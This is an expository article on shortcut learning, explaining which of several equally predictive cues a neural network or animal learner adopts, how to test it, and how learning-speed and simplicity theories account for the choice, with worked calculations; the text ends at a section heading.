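# Which of several equally predictive cues a learner adopts, and how to test it

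## Training data that several rules fit equally well

A learner, whether a computer program, an animal or a child, often meets examples in which several properties of the input predict the right answer equally well. Scimeca, Oh and colleagues (2021), in *Which Shortcut Cues Will DNNs Choose?*, mention ducks, which tend to sit on water in photographs. A program that learns to sort animal photographs can identify these ducks by either the bird or the water, and the photographs don't determine which it should use. Finding out which it does use requires a test that separates the two, such as a photograph of a duck on a lawn. Machine-learning researchers study this problem under the names of shortcut learning, spurious correlation and underspecification, while psychologists study it in animals and people who learn from redundant signals. Both groups want to know which property a given learner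 will adopt and how to find out.

Suppose a program learns from a training set of a thousand pictures. Half show a red circle and are labeled 1, and the other half show a blue square and are labeled 0.

A *cue* is a property of the input that a learner can use to predict the answer. Colour and shape are both cues here. A cue's *predictivity* is how often it alone gives the right answer on the training data. Colour and shape each have a predictivity of 100 per cent, so the training set is ambiguous. In the textbook *Trustworthy Machine Learning*, Mucsányi, Kirchhof and colleagues (2023) call such a setting underspecified. They call the data diagonal because, in a grid of colours against shapes, the training pictures fill only the diagonal.

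The cue a learner adopts depends on its *inductive bias*, meaning whatever makes it prefer one rule over another that fits the data equally well. In a neural network, a program whose behaviour depends on many adjustable numbers called weights, the bias can come from the network's layout, the weights' starting values or the training procedure. Ambiguous data make this bias easy to see, but Dasgupta, Grant and Griffiths (2021) point out in *Distinguishing rule- and exemplar-based generalization in learning systems* that some such bias is at work in all generalisation, because data never fully determine the answers to new inputs.

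If the designer of the thousand pictures wanted to detect circles, shape is the core cue and colour the spurious one. A learner that classifies by colour has then adopted a *proxy*, a cue that replaced the intended one because both fitted the training data. If the designer wanted to detect red things instead, colour is the core cue and shape the spurious one, even though the pictures are the same.

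*Shortcut Learning in Feature-Based Algorithm Selection* (2026) formally defines a spurious feature as one that carries information about the answer that the core feature lacks during training, but carries none once the system is in use. This definition is too narrow for the red circles, because anyone who knows the shape of a training picture already knows its colour. Colour therefore adds no information and would not count as spurious. A looser definition, that a spurious cue is one that predicts the answer only in the training data, is more useful here.

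### Four rules and two unseen combinations

Two colours and two shapes make four combinations. A rule assigns 0 or 1 to each, so there are 2⁴ = 16 possible rules. The training pictures fix the answers for red circles and blue squares, so 2² = 4 rules fit the training data. These four rules differ only on red squares and blue circles, which the training set does not contain.

| Rule: answer 1 if the object is... | Red circle (training) | Blue square (training) | Red square (unseen) | Blue circle (unseen) |
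|---|---|---|---|---|
| red ("colour") | 1 | 0 | 1 | 0 |
| round ("shape") | 1 | 0 | 0 | 1 |
| red and round ("both") | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| red or round ("either") | 1 | 0 | 1 | 1 |

One test picture is not enough to identify the learner's rule. If the learner answers 1 to a red square, the answer fits both the "colour" and "either" rules. If it answers 0, the answer fits "shape" and "both". The pair of test answers is needed to identify a single row.

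Experimenters do not always collect the pair of answers. Dasgupta and colleagues hold out one combination. In their conflict condition, where colour and shape are equally predictive, they interpret the learner's answer as a leaning towards one of the two features. They use further training conditions to study how learners combine features, but the table above shows that the conflict condition alone cannot exclude a learner that combines them. The last two rows of the table also need some caution. A learner that answers 0 to anything unfamiliar produces the same row as "both", without having learned that an object must be red and round.

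Unlike a rule, a network may also give different answers to pictures of the same kind, and its answers may vary between training runs that differ only in their *seed*, which sets the random starting point and data order. Suppose that, across all runs, half of the answers to red squares and half of the answers to blue circles are 1. Every run may be answering at random, or half of the runs may follow colour and the other half shape. The average over runs is the same in both cases, so the tester has to examine each run separately.

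The number of rules that fit the training data grows very quickly as inputs get richer. Scimeca and colleagues describe a design with three labels and three cues (colour, shape and size), each of which takes three values. Only 3 of the 27 combinations appear in training, and 3²⁴ rules, about 280 billion, fit them perfectly. Nearly all of these rules label the other 24 combinations arbitrarily, and in practice researchers test for the few rules that a person would think of. One advantage of this design over the red circles is that a single answer can identify the cue, provided the learner follows only one. For example, a small blue triangle can point to label 1 by its size, label 2 by its shape and label 3 by its colour.

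### Why more data of the same kind do not help

Add a million red circles and blue squares to the training set, and each of the four rules still gets every one of them right. For a learner that weighs rules by their probability, Bayes' theorem makes the point exact:

P(colour rule | data) / P(shape rule | data) = [P(data | colour rule) / P(data | shape rule)] × [P(colour rule) / P(shape rule)]

Both rules predict every training label, so the fraction in square brackets that contains the data equals 1, whether there are ten pictures or ten million. Training therefore leaves the odds unchanged. Neural networks do not literally carry out this calculation, but the same limit applies to them, because counting errors on these pictures cannot distinguish between rules that give the same answer for every picture.

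Two rules can fit the training data equally well even when neither is perfect. Suppose colour and shape each predict the label correctly 90 per cent of the time, but sometimes disagree. With two possible labels, exactly one cue is right in each disagreement, and because the cues are equally accurate overall, each is right in half of the disagreements. The data therefore don't favour colour alone over shape alone, although they may contain evidence about how best to combine the two.

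As a safeguard, machine learning researchers usually hold out part of the data as a test set and measure accuracy on it after training. If the test data come from the same source as the training data, they also lack examples that would tell the rules apart. The Gradient's *Shortcuts* describes a network that learned to sort pictures of stars and moons. In training, the stars always appeared at the top right or bottom left and the moons at the top left or bottom right. The network easily sorted new pictures that followed this pattern. It had been sorting by location, which the researchers discovered only when they moved the objects.

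*Underspecification Presents Challenges for Credibility in Modern Machine Learning* (2020) documents the same problem in computer vision, medical imaging, language processing and clinical risk prediction. One training procedure can return many predictors that score equally well on held-out data but behave very differently in deployment. *Predicting is not Understanding* (2022) builds on this by defining underspecification and counting the ways to fit the data that lead to different predictions outside the training distribution.

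Choosing between the rules requires information from outside the training data. One labelled red square eliminates two of the four rules, and a labelled blue circle then leaves only one. Mucsányi and colleagues observe that without such information, anyone who picks the deployment task after training can make the model fail by basing the task on a cue the model did not use. They add that conference papers claiming to solve the problem from diagonal data alone usually rely on unstated extra information.

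Bender, Knopp and colleagues (2026), in *Photoacoustic device fingerprints induce bias in deep learning models*, trained networks to detect peripheral artery disease from photoacoustic images, which scanners produce by sending pulses of light into tissue and recording the resulting ultrasound. The images came from two scanners of the same model, each with its own pattern of noise and sensor faults. When scanner and diagnosis were correlated in the training data, the classifier did well on test images with the same correlation, but its performance fell steadily as the correlation weakened and then reversed. When the scanner predicted the diagnosis perfectly in training, the classifier's predictions depended on the scanner alone. The visible signs of disease may not have predicted the diagnosis perfectly, so the two cues were probably not equally predictive.

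### Three tests of behaviour

A *conflict test* presents an item whose cues point to different answers, such as the red square, and shows which cue the learner follows. A *single-cue test* presents one cue while the other is absent or neutral, such as a grey circle or a red smear without a definite outline, and shows whether that cue is enough by itself. A *suppression test* degrades one cue in ordinary items and measures the loss of accuracy, which shows how much the learner's normal performance depends on that cue.

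These questions can have different answers even for the four simple rules. Assume that the learner treats grey as "not red" and a smear as "not round". Drain the colour from the training pictures, and the "colour" rule drops to 50 per cent, because it now answers 0 to everything. The "shape" rule stays at 100. The "both" rule drops to 50 whichever cue goes missing. The "either" rule loses nothing in either case, since the remaining cue covers for the missing one, and a tester who looked only at losses of accuracy would conclude that this learner relies on neither colour nor shape. Single-cue items correct the mistake: the learner answers 1 to the grey circle and 1 to the red smear. (With only two cues, complete suppression of one leaves a single-cue item for the other, so both tests can use the same pictures. Photographs hold many more cues, and there the items differ.)

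Researchers disagree about which test to trust. Burgert, Stoll and colleagues (2025), in *ImageNet-trained CNNs are not biased towards texture*, favour suppression. They argue that a model may follow one cue in a conflict because that cue is more salient there, yet rely heavily on the other in natural pictures. The distinction is sound, but Jiang, Luo and colleagues (2026), in *Revisiting Shape and Texture Reliance with Category-Separability-Calibrated Suppression*, identify a weakness in suppression. The drop in accuracy depends both on how much the model relies on the cue and on how much useful information the degradation destroyed. Blurring a picture and warping it have no common scale of strength, so a larger drop under one of them does not by itself establish greater reliance on the cue it degrades.

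Conflict scores can also mislead because testers often report them as a ratio, the number of answers that follow one cue divided by the number that follow either. Kim, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *On the Reliability of Cue Conflict and Beyond*, compare a model that scores 8 per cent on one cue and 2 per cent on the other with a model that scores 80 and 20. The ratio is 0.8 for both, although the first model barely responds to either cue. The ratio can also rise because a model has become less sensitive to the other cue. Kim and colleagues therefore measure each cue separately, on single-cue images. But a network trained only on coloured images may misclassify a grey circle because that kind of image is new to it.

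All of these tests require the tester to have thought of the right cue. The Gradient recounts an experiment at Oxford in which rats, despite their poor colour vision, seemed to find their way through a maze by subtle differences of colour, but were actually smelling the paint. Mucsányi and colleagues describe a partial safeguard, which is to alter or remove the intended cue and check whether the learner still performs well. If it does, it is using something else, even if nobody yet knows what. To find out, the tester has to alter the suspected cue without changing the others.

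### Representation, reliance and availability

Researchers can also examine a network's activations, the lists of numbers its layers compute from each input, by training a simple linear classifier to read colour or shape from them. The classifier's accuracy is the cue's *decodability*, which Hermann and Lampinen (2020) use in *What shapes feature representations?* to define what a network represents. *Reliance*, by contrast, is how much the network's answers depend on the cue. A network that sorts the red circles and blue squares entirely by colour may still encode every object's shape in its activations.

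There is strong evidence for distinguishing whether a cue can be decoded from a network from whether the network uses it. Hermann and Lampinen decoded visual features well above chance from untrained networks, which have not learned to use any cue for a task. *Probing the Probing Paradigm* (2020) reports similar decoding accuracy for linguistic properties whether or not the network's task required them. *Causality ≠ Decodability, and Vice Versa* (2025) finds mismatches in both directions in networks that count objects. In the final layer, a classifier could read the count from the activations for the objects, but replacing those activations no longer affected the answer. In the middle layers, replacing them did flip answers, although classifiers recovered little of the count.

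High decodability is therefore weak evidence of reliance. To get evidence of reliance from inside the network, a researcher has to intervene, for instance by erasing the information the classifier found and then measuring behaviour. According to *Decodability is Not Causality* (2026), earlier work of this kind found that decoding accuracy need not correlate with importance to the task. Still, it is useful to know that an unused cue is present. *Last Layer Re-Training is Sufficient for Robustness to Spurious Correlations* (2022) shows that networks that appear to rely heavily on spurious cues often learn the core cues too, and that retraining only the last layer can shift reliance to the core cues.

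Equally predictive cues can also differ in *availability*, which Hermann, Mobahi and colleagues (2023) define in *On the Foundations of Shortcut Learning* as how easily a learner can extract a cue from the input. Predictivity depends only on the training data, whereas availability also depends on the learner. A network that receives pixel values has colour in every pixel but must compare many pixels to detect roundness. A colour-blind animal can see the circle's outline but not its redness. A cue that covers more of the picture is also easier to pick up. Hermann and colleagues found that a large enough advantage in availability can outweigh a disadvantage in predictivity. Making two cues equally predictive therefore removes only one of the reasons a learner might favour one of them.

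## Theories of which cue wins

Theorists explain the choice between equally predictive cues in two main ways. Learning-speed theories hold that the cue learned faster wins because it removes the errors from which the learner could have learned the other cue. Simplicity theories hold that, among rules that fit the training data equally well, the learner is more likely to end with the one that has the higher prior probability, usually the simpler one. Both predict that colour will tend to win over shape, since colour is present in every pixel and takes few words to describe. A network that sorts red circles and blue squares by colour therefore doesn't support one theory over the other.

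### Two cues sharing one error

Give each training picture a label y, which is +1 for a red circle and −1 for a blue square. Let the learner receive two numbers per picture, a·y for colour and b·y for shape. The sizes a and b are the cues' strengths. Both cues equal the label up to scale, so both have a predictivity of 100 per cent. A linear network multiplies each number by a weight and adds the results:

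output = w_A·(a·y) + w_B·(b·y) = (a·w_A + b·w_B)·y

The output equals the label whenever a·w_A + b·w_B = 1, and infinitely many pairs of weights satisfy this. If colour has strength a = 2 and shape has strength b = 1, the pair (0.5, 0) uses colour alone, (0, 1) uses shape alone and (0.4, 0.2) uses both.

Gradient descent, the standard training procedure, repeatedly changes each weight a little in the direction that reduces the loss. Take the loss to be half the squared error, and write E = 1 − a·w_A − b·w_B for the error that remains. Then w_A grows at the rate a·E and w_B at the rate b·E. If both weights start from zero, their ratio is a : b at every moment of training, because they share the same E. Setting w_A = c·a and w_B = c·b in the condition for a perfect fit gives c = 1/(a² + b²), so the part of the output that comes from colour is

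a·w_A = a²/(a² + b²)

A stronger cue gets a larger weight, and that weight then multiplies a larger input, so strength increases the cue's influence twice. If colour has strength 2 and shape has strength 1, their weights are 0.4 and 0.2, and their shares of the output are 0.8 and 0.2. On a red square, colour contributes +0.8 and shape −0.2, so the output is +0.6 and the network responds according to colour.

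The other tests would miss this. The output is 0.2·y with colour removed and 0.8·y with shape removed, so it has the right sign either way. A tester who counted errors would therefore find that suppressing either cue adds no errors and that each cue is sufficient alone.

*Implicit Bias of SGD for Diagonal Linear Networks* (2021) restates the result that, in least-squares problems, gradient descent converges to the perfect solution nearest its starting point. Starting from zero, it therefore reaches the weights (0.4, 0.2) on colour and shape, whose squared distance from zero is 0.2, compared with 0.25 for colour alone and 1 for shape alone. Colour gets the larger weight because of this distance rule, not because gradient descent favours colour as such.

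Psychologists had the same arithmetic long before. Robert Rescorla and Allan Wagner proposed in 1972 that an animal changes the associative strength V of each signal present on a trial according to the error of all the signals together:

ΔV_A = α_A·β·(λ − V_A − V_B)

Here α_A is the salience of signal A, β is a learning rate that depends on the reward, and λ is the most that the reward can support. The equation for B is the same with α_B in place of α_A. If V_A and V_B start at zero, they stay in the ratio α_A : α_B and grow until they add up to λ, so A ends at λ·α_A/(α_A + α_B). Saliences of 4 and 1, for example, give 0.8 and 0.2 of λ. The weaker signal would have reached λ if trained alone, which is how the rule accounts for overshadowing. The linear network follows this rule exactly. Its colour contribution, V_A = a·w_A, grows at the rate a²·E, so salience corresponds to squared strength.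 This match does not show that animals square the strength of a signal, because salience is a free quantity in the rule and the experimenter has to estimate it for each signal.

### What a second layer changes

Now let each weight be the square of an adjustable parameter: w_A = u² and w_B = v². This is a small model of a network with two layers, in which a signal passes through two multiplications on its way to the output. The chain rule gives du/dt = 2a·u·E, and therefore

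dw_A/dt = 4a·w_A·E and dw_B/dt = 4b·w_B·E

Each weight now grows in proportion to its own size, so a lead compounds. If w_B has grown by a factor R, w_A has grown by R^(a/b), which is R² for strengths of 2 and 1. Let both weights start at 0.0001. Training stops when the output fits the label:

2 × 0.0001 × R² + 1 × 0.0001 × R = 1

The positive solution is R ≈ 70.5. Shape ends with about 0.7 per cent of the output and colour with 99.3 per cent. Repeating the calculation with other starting weights, with a cube in place of the square, and with a smaller difference in strength gives the following shares for the stronger cue.

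| How the weight depends on its parameter | Starting weight | Strengths 2 and 1 | Strengths 1.1 and 1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| the parameter itself | 0 | 80% | 55% |
| its square | 0.1 | 80% | 56% |
| its square | 0.0001 | 99.3% | 71% |
| its cube | 0.0001 | 99.93% | 96% |

Judging by the table, depth can turn a mild preference into a nearly exclusive one, provided training starts from small weights. With a starting weight of 0.1, the preferred cue's lead compounds little in the squared network, and the split is back at 80 to 20.

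The result also depends on each cue having its own chain of parameters, an arrangement called a diagonal network. In a fully connected linear network, the two cues feed the same hidden units, and every update to a unit's incoming weights has the proportions a : b. From small starting weights, such a network ends at 80 to 20 again, however many layers it has. *A Unifying View on Implicit Bias in Training Linear Neural Networks* (2020) gives an example in which fully connected, diagonal and convolutional networks start with identical overall coefficients but follow different paths on the same task. Depth therefore predicts which cue wins mainly when the cues have separate routes through the network. Networks with nonlinear units can develop such routes because different units respond to different inputs. This may be part of the reason why deeper networks relied more on the more available cue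 in experiments by Hermann and colleagues.

*Alternating Gradient Flows* (2025) describes the corresponding process in two-layer nonlinear networks. The loss stays on a plateau while dormant units compete to align with a useful feature, drops as the network learns that feature, and then reaches the next plateau. When the cues are fully redundant, learning the first can remove nearly all of the error. This leaves little error for the second cue to reduce, so the network may not learn it.

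### Gradient starvation

Classifiers usually train on cross-entropy instead of squared error. For a single example with two possible labels, this loss is log(1 + e^(−m)), where the margin m is the output multiplied by the true label. The example's gradient on the weights is proportional to 1/(1 + e^m), which is 0.5 for an untrained network with a margin of 0. Once colour alone has raised the margin to 5, this factor falls to 0.0067, so the gradient left for learning shape is about 75 times weaker.

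*On the Learning Dynamics of Deep Neural Networks* (2018) named this effect *gradient starvation*. In its model, one feature appears in every example of a class and another in only some, and the frequent feature slows the learning of the rarer one.

In *Gradient Starvation*, Pezeshki, Kaba and colleagues (2020) trained a network of 500 hidden units to separate two classes of points in a plane. When no straight line separated the classes, the network learned a curved boundary that used both coordinates. The researchers then shifted the points slightly, so that a straight line could just separate the classes. The network now used the horizontal coordinate and ignored the vertical one, although the boundary passed very close to the points. Longer training, weight decay, dropout, a different optimiser and a different architecture all failed to restore the curved boundary.

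Their formal definition concerns a network's final response to each feature. Feature 1 starves feature 2 if increasing the strength of feature 1 lowers the response to feature 2 at the end of training:

dz₂*/d(s₁²) < 0

Here z₂* is the final response to feature 2 and s₁ is the strength of feature 1. The linear network behaves this way too, since raising colour's strength from 2 to 3 cuts shape's share from 0.2 to 0.1. Pezeshki and colleagues prove that starvation occurs under cross-entropy when the two features differ in strength and training couples them. The proof assumes two labels, a penalty on large weights, weak coupling, and a network so wide that its output is effectively a linear function of its weights.

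The theorem covers cues that overlap in part, but the fully ambiguous case of the red circles needs the direct calculation above. The theorem's features come from a singular value decomposition of the training data, which finds directions that vary separately. In the linear example colour and shape never vary separately, so the decomposition returns a single feature that mixes them in the ratio a : b. Hermann and colleagues raise the related objection that strength in this sense confounds predictivity with availability, because a feature can be strong either because it occurs in more of the examples or because it is easy to extract.

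Pezeshki and colleagues also derive a remedy, *spectral decoupling*, which penalises large outputs instead of large weights. The penalty keeps the network from becoming very confident from one feature alone, so the training examples continue to teach it the others. In the example with points in a plane, it restored the curved boundary.

### Shortcuts as leading eigenfunctions

A more general version of the speed theory uses the *neural tangent kernel*, which measures how much a small training step on one input changes the network's output on another. In the limit of very wide networks, the kernel stays fixed during training, and one can predict the whole course of learning from it. The kernel has characteristic patterns of output, its *eigenfunctions*, each with an eigenvalue λ that determines how fast the network learns it. Under squared error, the error along an eigenfunction shrinks as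 e^(−ηλt), where η is the learning rate and t the training time. If two eigenfunctions have eigenvalues 4 and 1, then by the time the network has removed 99 per cent of the error along the first, 32 per cent remains along the second.

Lim, Kim and Moon (2026) argue in *Shortcut Features as Top Eigenfunctions of NTK* that shortcut features are the eigenfunctions of the neural tangent kernel (NTK) with the largest eigenvalues. They analyse a linear network on data that fall into clusters, most of which share the shortcut, like waterbirds photographed over water. A direction that points towards the large clusters has a large eigenvalue, so the network learns it early.

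Speed alone would not settle the final choice, since a slow feature might catch up. Lim and colleagues therefore also calculate the weights after training has converged. When the cluster means are perpendicular, the weight on the direction of cluster k has the size

π_k·‖μ_k‖ / (σ² + π_k·‖μ_k‖²)

where π_k is the cluster's share of the data, μ_k its mean and σ² the average variance within clusters. Take means of length 1 and two clusters that hold 40 and 10 per cent of the data. With a variance of 1 the weights are 0.29 and 0.09, so the large cluster has three times the influence. With a variance of 0.01 they are 0.98 and 0.91, and its advantage has almost gone. The scatter within clusters, which some earlier analyses assumed away, is what lets the majority pattern keep its influence.

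This result is also relevant to spectral decoupling, because Lim and colleagues prove that, as its penalty on outputs becomes very strong, the boundary approaches the one squared error would produce. That boundary still leans towards the shortcut, so cross-entropy's tendency to keep enlarging margins is only part of the cause.

They tested the idea on a pretrained 18-layer image network, using one dataset of birds against land or water and another of celebrity faces. Labels based on the shortcut aligned better with the leading eigenfunctions than the true labels did. In a simpler task, where a patch in the corner of a digit image predicted the label, enlarging the patch from 1 × 1 to 7 × 7 pixels increased the alignment. However, the researchers found the shortcut labels by inspecting the trained network's predictions, so the experiment on photographs explains the network's choice only after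 the fact. The theory also covers only linear networks of infinite width. A larger cluster mean raises the eigenvalue but can lower the final weight, so a cue that is learned faster may have less lasting influence.

Hermann and colleagues give the most direct kernel result for equally predictive cues. They prove that linear networks are not biased towards the more available cue, whereas networks of rectified linear units, which output zero for negative inputs, are. The linear result is consistent with the 80 to 20 split, though it seems at first to contradict it, because the single eigenfunction they derive for the linear case weights the cues by strength. On training items, this eigenfunction yields exactly the shares a² and b² when predictivity is equal.

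The two statements concern different things. Hermann and colleagues rescale one cue in the inputs that supply the training signal, hold the eigenfunctions fixed, and test whether the form of the learned function changes. A linear network has only one eigenfunction here, so rescaling can change the size of its output but not its form, and the measure is zero for both cues. The measure does not show how much of that eigenfunction's output comes from colour and how much from shape. Their experiments also used cues that were each right 90 per cent of the time and sometimes disagreed. Such data determine a best weighting of the cues, which a linear model can reach whatever the scale of its inputs. The linear bias appears when different weightings fit the data equally well, as with the red circles.

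For rectified units, their theorem shows that when two cues are equally predictive, the network is biased towards the more available one, whatever the cues' strengths. The difference first appears in the ninth derivative of their measure, after a quadratic approximation to the kernel, so the theorem gives the direction of the bias but little information about its size.

### Prior odds between rules

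According to *Implicit Bias of (Stochastic) Gradient Descent on Deep Linear Diagonal Networks* (2026), a popular hypothesis is that training works because gradient methods favour low-complexity networks. Simplicity theories start from this hypothesis and do not consider the steps of training.

When two rules fit the training data equally well, the data cannot shift the odds between them, so the choice depends on the prior. A common prior assigns probability 2^(−L) to a rule whose shortest description takes L bits, so each additional bit halves the probability. If the colour rule takes 20 bits and the shape rule 30, the prior odds are 2¹⁰ (1024) to 1 in favour of colour.

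Some Bayesians regard such a prior as unnecessary. *The Principles of Deep Learning Theory* (2021), a textbook, follows the physicist David MacKay in arguing that Bayesian comparison automatically penalises complicated models through the probability they assign to the data. This is true when comparing families of rules. Suppose there are 4 possible colour rules and 64 possible shape rules, each family spreads its probability evenly over its rules, and one rule in each family fits the data. The data then have probability 1/4 under the colour family and 1/64 under the shape family, which favours colour by 16 to 1. But someone must first group the rules into families and spread the probability evenly within each. When comparing two fixed rules that both fit, there is no automatic penalty, and only the prior can separate them.

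Where would a neural network get a prior? Valle Pérez, Camargo and Louis (2018), in *Deep learning generalizes because the parameter-function map is biased towards simple functions*, propose that it comes from the relation between weights and behaviour. Draw all the weights at random and see which function the network computes. Many settings of the weights give the same function, and some functions have far more settings than others. A network answers 0 to everything, for example, whenever its last unit has a sufficiently negative offset, almost regardless of the remaining weights. An irregular function needs many weights to take particular values together. The researchers apply a bound from algorithmic information theory:

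p(f) ≤ 2^(−a·K(f) + b)

Here p(f) is the probability that random weights produce the function f, and a and b are constants that depend on the network but not on f (they are unrelated to the cue strengths). K(f) approximates the function's Kolmogorov complexity, the length of the shortest program that produces it. No procedure can compute that length exactly, so the researchers use substitutes such as the compressed size of the function's output table.

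The bound applies if the map from weights to functions is simple to describe and many settings of the weights produce the same function. It limits how probable a complex function can be but doesn't guarantee that a simple one is probable. Related results show, however, that functions drawn at random typically lie near the limit. The bound's constants also matter for the choice between cues. If a is 0.5, a description 10 bits shorter raises the limit by a factor of 32, compared with 1024 if a is 1.

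Valle Pérez and colleagues tested the idea on a network with seven inputs, each 0 or 1. There are 128 possible input combinations and 2¹²⁸ possible functions, so if all functions were equally likely, each would have a probability of about 3 × 10⁻³⁹. They drew up to ten billion sets of weights and found that a few functions came up often, all of them with low complexity. The fitted curve implied that the functions' probabilities range over about 39 orders of magnitude. A larger image network, sampled on 1,000 photographs, showed the same relation between probability and complexity. Scimeca and colleagues found that networks prefer colour to shape. They measured colour as the less complex cue and use the bound to explain the preference.

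### Whether trained networks behave like samples from the prior

The bound applies to networks whose weights are drawn at random until a set fits the data. It is relevant to trained networks only if gradient descent finds the same functions as this random search, with roughly the same frequencies.

Mingard, Valle-Pérez and colleagues (2020), in *Is SGD a Bayesian sampler?*, trained networks on 10,000 pictures of handwritten digits to tell odd from even, stopped when all the training answers were right, and recorded the answers on 100 further pictures. Of about 10³⁰ possible sets of answers, a few tens accounted for 90 per cent of the outcomes in a million training runs. The researchers then estimated how often random weights that fit the training data would give each set of answers, using a mathematical approximation that is exact for infinitely wide networks. The same sets dominated, and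 their estimated probabilities were typically within a factor of ten of their frequencies in the training runs. They found similar agreement for clothing images, film reviews and several variants of gradient descent.

A correlation of this kind could arise because both procedures track something else, such as the right answers. Mingard, Rees and colleagues (2023), in *Do deep neural networks have an inbuilt Occam's razor?*, therefore changed the prior. In networks with a certain smooth activation function, drawing the starting weights from a wider distribution weakens the preference for simple functions. These networks fitted the training data as well as before but made many more mistakes on new inputs when the target function was simple. Multiplying the altered prior by the fit to the data predicted the main trends in the complexity of the functions that training found. This is better evidence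 than the correlation, but widening the distribution also changed where gradient descent started and therefore the path of training, which a learning-speed theorist would expect to matter.

Peleg and Hein (2024), in *Bias of Stochastic Gradient Descent or the Architecture*, report contrary evidence. Using a small image network and 16 pictures of the digits 0 and 7, they drew random weights until they had 2,000 networks that labelled all 16 pictures correctly, and trained another 2,000 to do so by gradient descent. Chiang and colleagues had earlier found little difference between the two kinds of network in accuracy on new pictures. With the same starting weights, Peleg and Hein also found little difference, with 82.8 per cent accuracy for the random networks and 83.6 per cent for the trained ones. Those starting weights were so large that training nearly stopped once a network labelled the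 16 pictures correctly. With the smaller starting weights that practitioners use, the trained networks reached 96.3 per cent, while the accuracy of the random networks did not change.

Peleg and Hein also varied the networks' width and depth. Greater width improved the trained networks but barely changed the random ones, so the benefit came from gradient descent. Adding depth harmed both kinds similarly, which suggests that the architecture caused the harm.

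The results conflict less than the titles suggest. With 10,000 pictures, the data rule out most functions that generalise badly, so two procedures that choose among the rest are likely to agree. With 16 pictures, many more functions still fit the data, and gradient descent makes a large difference. An ambiguous training set doesn't determine which cue is learned, however many pictures it contains, so in that respect it resembles the 16-picture experiment. The prior over random networks probably indicates which cues are serious candidates, but it is weaker evidence about which of two candidates will win. None of these three experiments tested equally predictive cues against each other.

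### Goodman's riddle

In *Fact, Fiction, and Forecast* (1955), the philosopher Nelson Goodman posed the standard objection to any appeal to simplicity. A thing is "grue" if it is green and examined before a certain future date, or blue and not examined before then. Every emerald examined so far is both green and grue. The evidence therefore fits "all emeralds are green" and "all emeralds are grue" equally well, but the two hypotheses predict different colors for emeralds first examined after that date.

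Whether "green" is simpler than "grue", judged by the length of their definitions, depends on which words one starts with. The definition of "grue" mentions a date when it is written in terms of "green" and "blue". But a speaker who starts with "grue" and its counterpart "bleen", which swaps the two colours, has to define "green" as grue if examined before the date and bleen otherwise.

The same trick works on the red circles. Suppose an object is "matched" if it is a red circle or a blue square, and "unmatched" if it is a red square or a blue circle. In a language whose basic words are "round" and "matched", the shape rule takes one word, while "red" becomes "round and matched, or neither round nor matched". The colour rule is now longer, although the pictures haven't changed.

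The same objection applies to Kolmogorov complexity. Changing the programming language alters every description length by at most a fixed amount, the length of a program that translates between the languages. That amount is negligible for very long descriptions, but it matters for the colour and shape rules. A difference of ten bits favours one rule over the other by 1024 to 1, and a translator can easily be longer than that.

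A defender of the simplicity theory can answer that the theorist doesn't get to choose the language, because the network's fixed input format and architecture determine which rules are short for it. A network that receives pixels gets redness almost directly, since redness is a number in the input. It has no such number for "matched", and would have to compute colour and shape and then compare them. If an engineer supplied "round" and "matched" as the two inputs instead, the network would have the other language, and the prediction should change too.

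Marty, Elmoznino and colleagues (2026), in *A Compression Perspective on Simplicity Bias*, make this answer measurable by defining a rule's description length relative to a learner. To measure the length of the colour rule, they shuffle the other cues so that only colour is informative, train the learner on more and more examples, and record how badly it predicts the next ones. The length is the total excess loss, in bits, before the learner's predictions settle. A rule is therefore short if the learner needs few examples to acquire it.

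Their theory also covers cues that differ in predictivity. The learner should choose the rule with the smallest sum of two costs:

total cost = L(rule) + N × (excess bits per example)

When two rules fit the training examples equally well, encoding the examples takes the same number of bits with either rule, so the rule with the shorter description wins however many examples there are. Suppose instead that a shape rule takes 500 more bits to describe than a colour rule but saves 0.1 bits on each example. The colour rule should win up to 5,000 examples, and the shape rule beyond that.

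Marty and colleagues checked such turning points on coloured pictures of digits with a small pattern of dots at the edge. They varied how reliable the cues were and how many dot patterns a network had to memorise, and measured reliance on each cue by shuffling one cue at a time in the test pictures. The predicted and observed turning points correlated at 0.976, but the networks shifted gradually from one cue to the other, whereas the theory predicts an abrupt switch.

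This is a good answer to the charge that simplicity theorists can pick whatever language suits the result, because the measurement on separate data comes before the choice of cue. It does not answer Goodman's own question, which was which prediction about emeralds we are entitled to make, because a network's input format does not determine that. He proposed that we are entitled to predict with "green" because it has a record of use in successful predictions and "grue" has none. Marty and colleagues similarly suggest that earlier training on varied data should shorten the description of rules that draw on what a network has already learned. If so, the same cue can have a shorter description for a pretrained network than for a new one.

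### Where the predictions differ

Suppose that a faint red tint covers every picture with label 1, while a bold outline is round for label 1 and square for label 0. The tint is simpler to describe in ordinary terms, because it needs only one threshold on average redness, while roundness requires comparing many pixels. If the simpler cue wins, the network should follow the tint. But if the first layer delivers the tint with strength 0.1 and roundness with strength 1, the linear calculation gives the tint about 1 per cent of the output, and the network should follow the outline. Making the tint ten times stronger would raise its share to 50 per cent, but would barely change the length of the rule "answer 1 if the picture is reddish".

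The disagreement narrows when theorists measure simplicity on the learner itself. A tint that is barely visible to a network may take many examples to learn, and it would then have a long description on the measure that Marty and colleagues use. The prior over random networks also depends on strength. If the linear network has strengths 2 for colour and 1 for shape, and both weights are drawn from the same bell curve, then a fraction 1 − (2/π)·arctan(1/2), or about 70 per cent, of the weight pairs that label the training pictures correctly will follow colour on a red square. With strengths 10 and 1, the fraction is about 94 per cent. So a simplicity theory that takes its description language from the network is less independent of strength and harder to tell apart from a theory of learning speed.

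Even then, the two differ in some ways, for example in how much the outcome varies between seeds. If training resembled sampling from the prior, about 70 per cent of seeds would follow colour in the conflict test and about 30 per cent would follow shape. Gradient descent from zero weights follows colour every time. Large random starting weights bring the two closer, because gradient descent on these pictures moves the weights only along the direction (a, b) and leaves the rest of the random start in place. Variation between seeds, and how it depends on the size of the starting weights, therefore helps distinguish the two in a way that the average preference does not.

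Hermann and colleagues built a generator of artificial data that could separate the theories more directly. One control amplifies a cue, and another passes it through layers of a random network, so that a learner must undo a more complicated transformation to recover it. They found that using either control to make a cue relatively more available increased reliance on it. Comparing a heavily transformed but amplified cue with a plain but faint one would show how much amplification makes up for a given amount of complexity.

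Even when the theories agree on which cue wins, they can also differ about what the network has learned. The linear network blends its cues, with 0.8 of the output from colour and 0.2 from shape, whereas a learner that had adopted the short rule "red" would ignore shape. Both answer 1 for an ordinary red square. If the square's shape signal is five times stronger than in training, the blended output becomes 0.8 − 5 × 0.2 = −0.2 and the network's answer changes to 0, but the colour rule still gives 1.

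## Networks trained on cues made equally predictive

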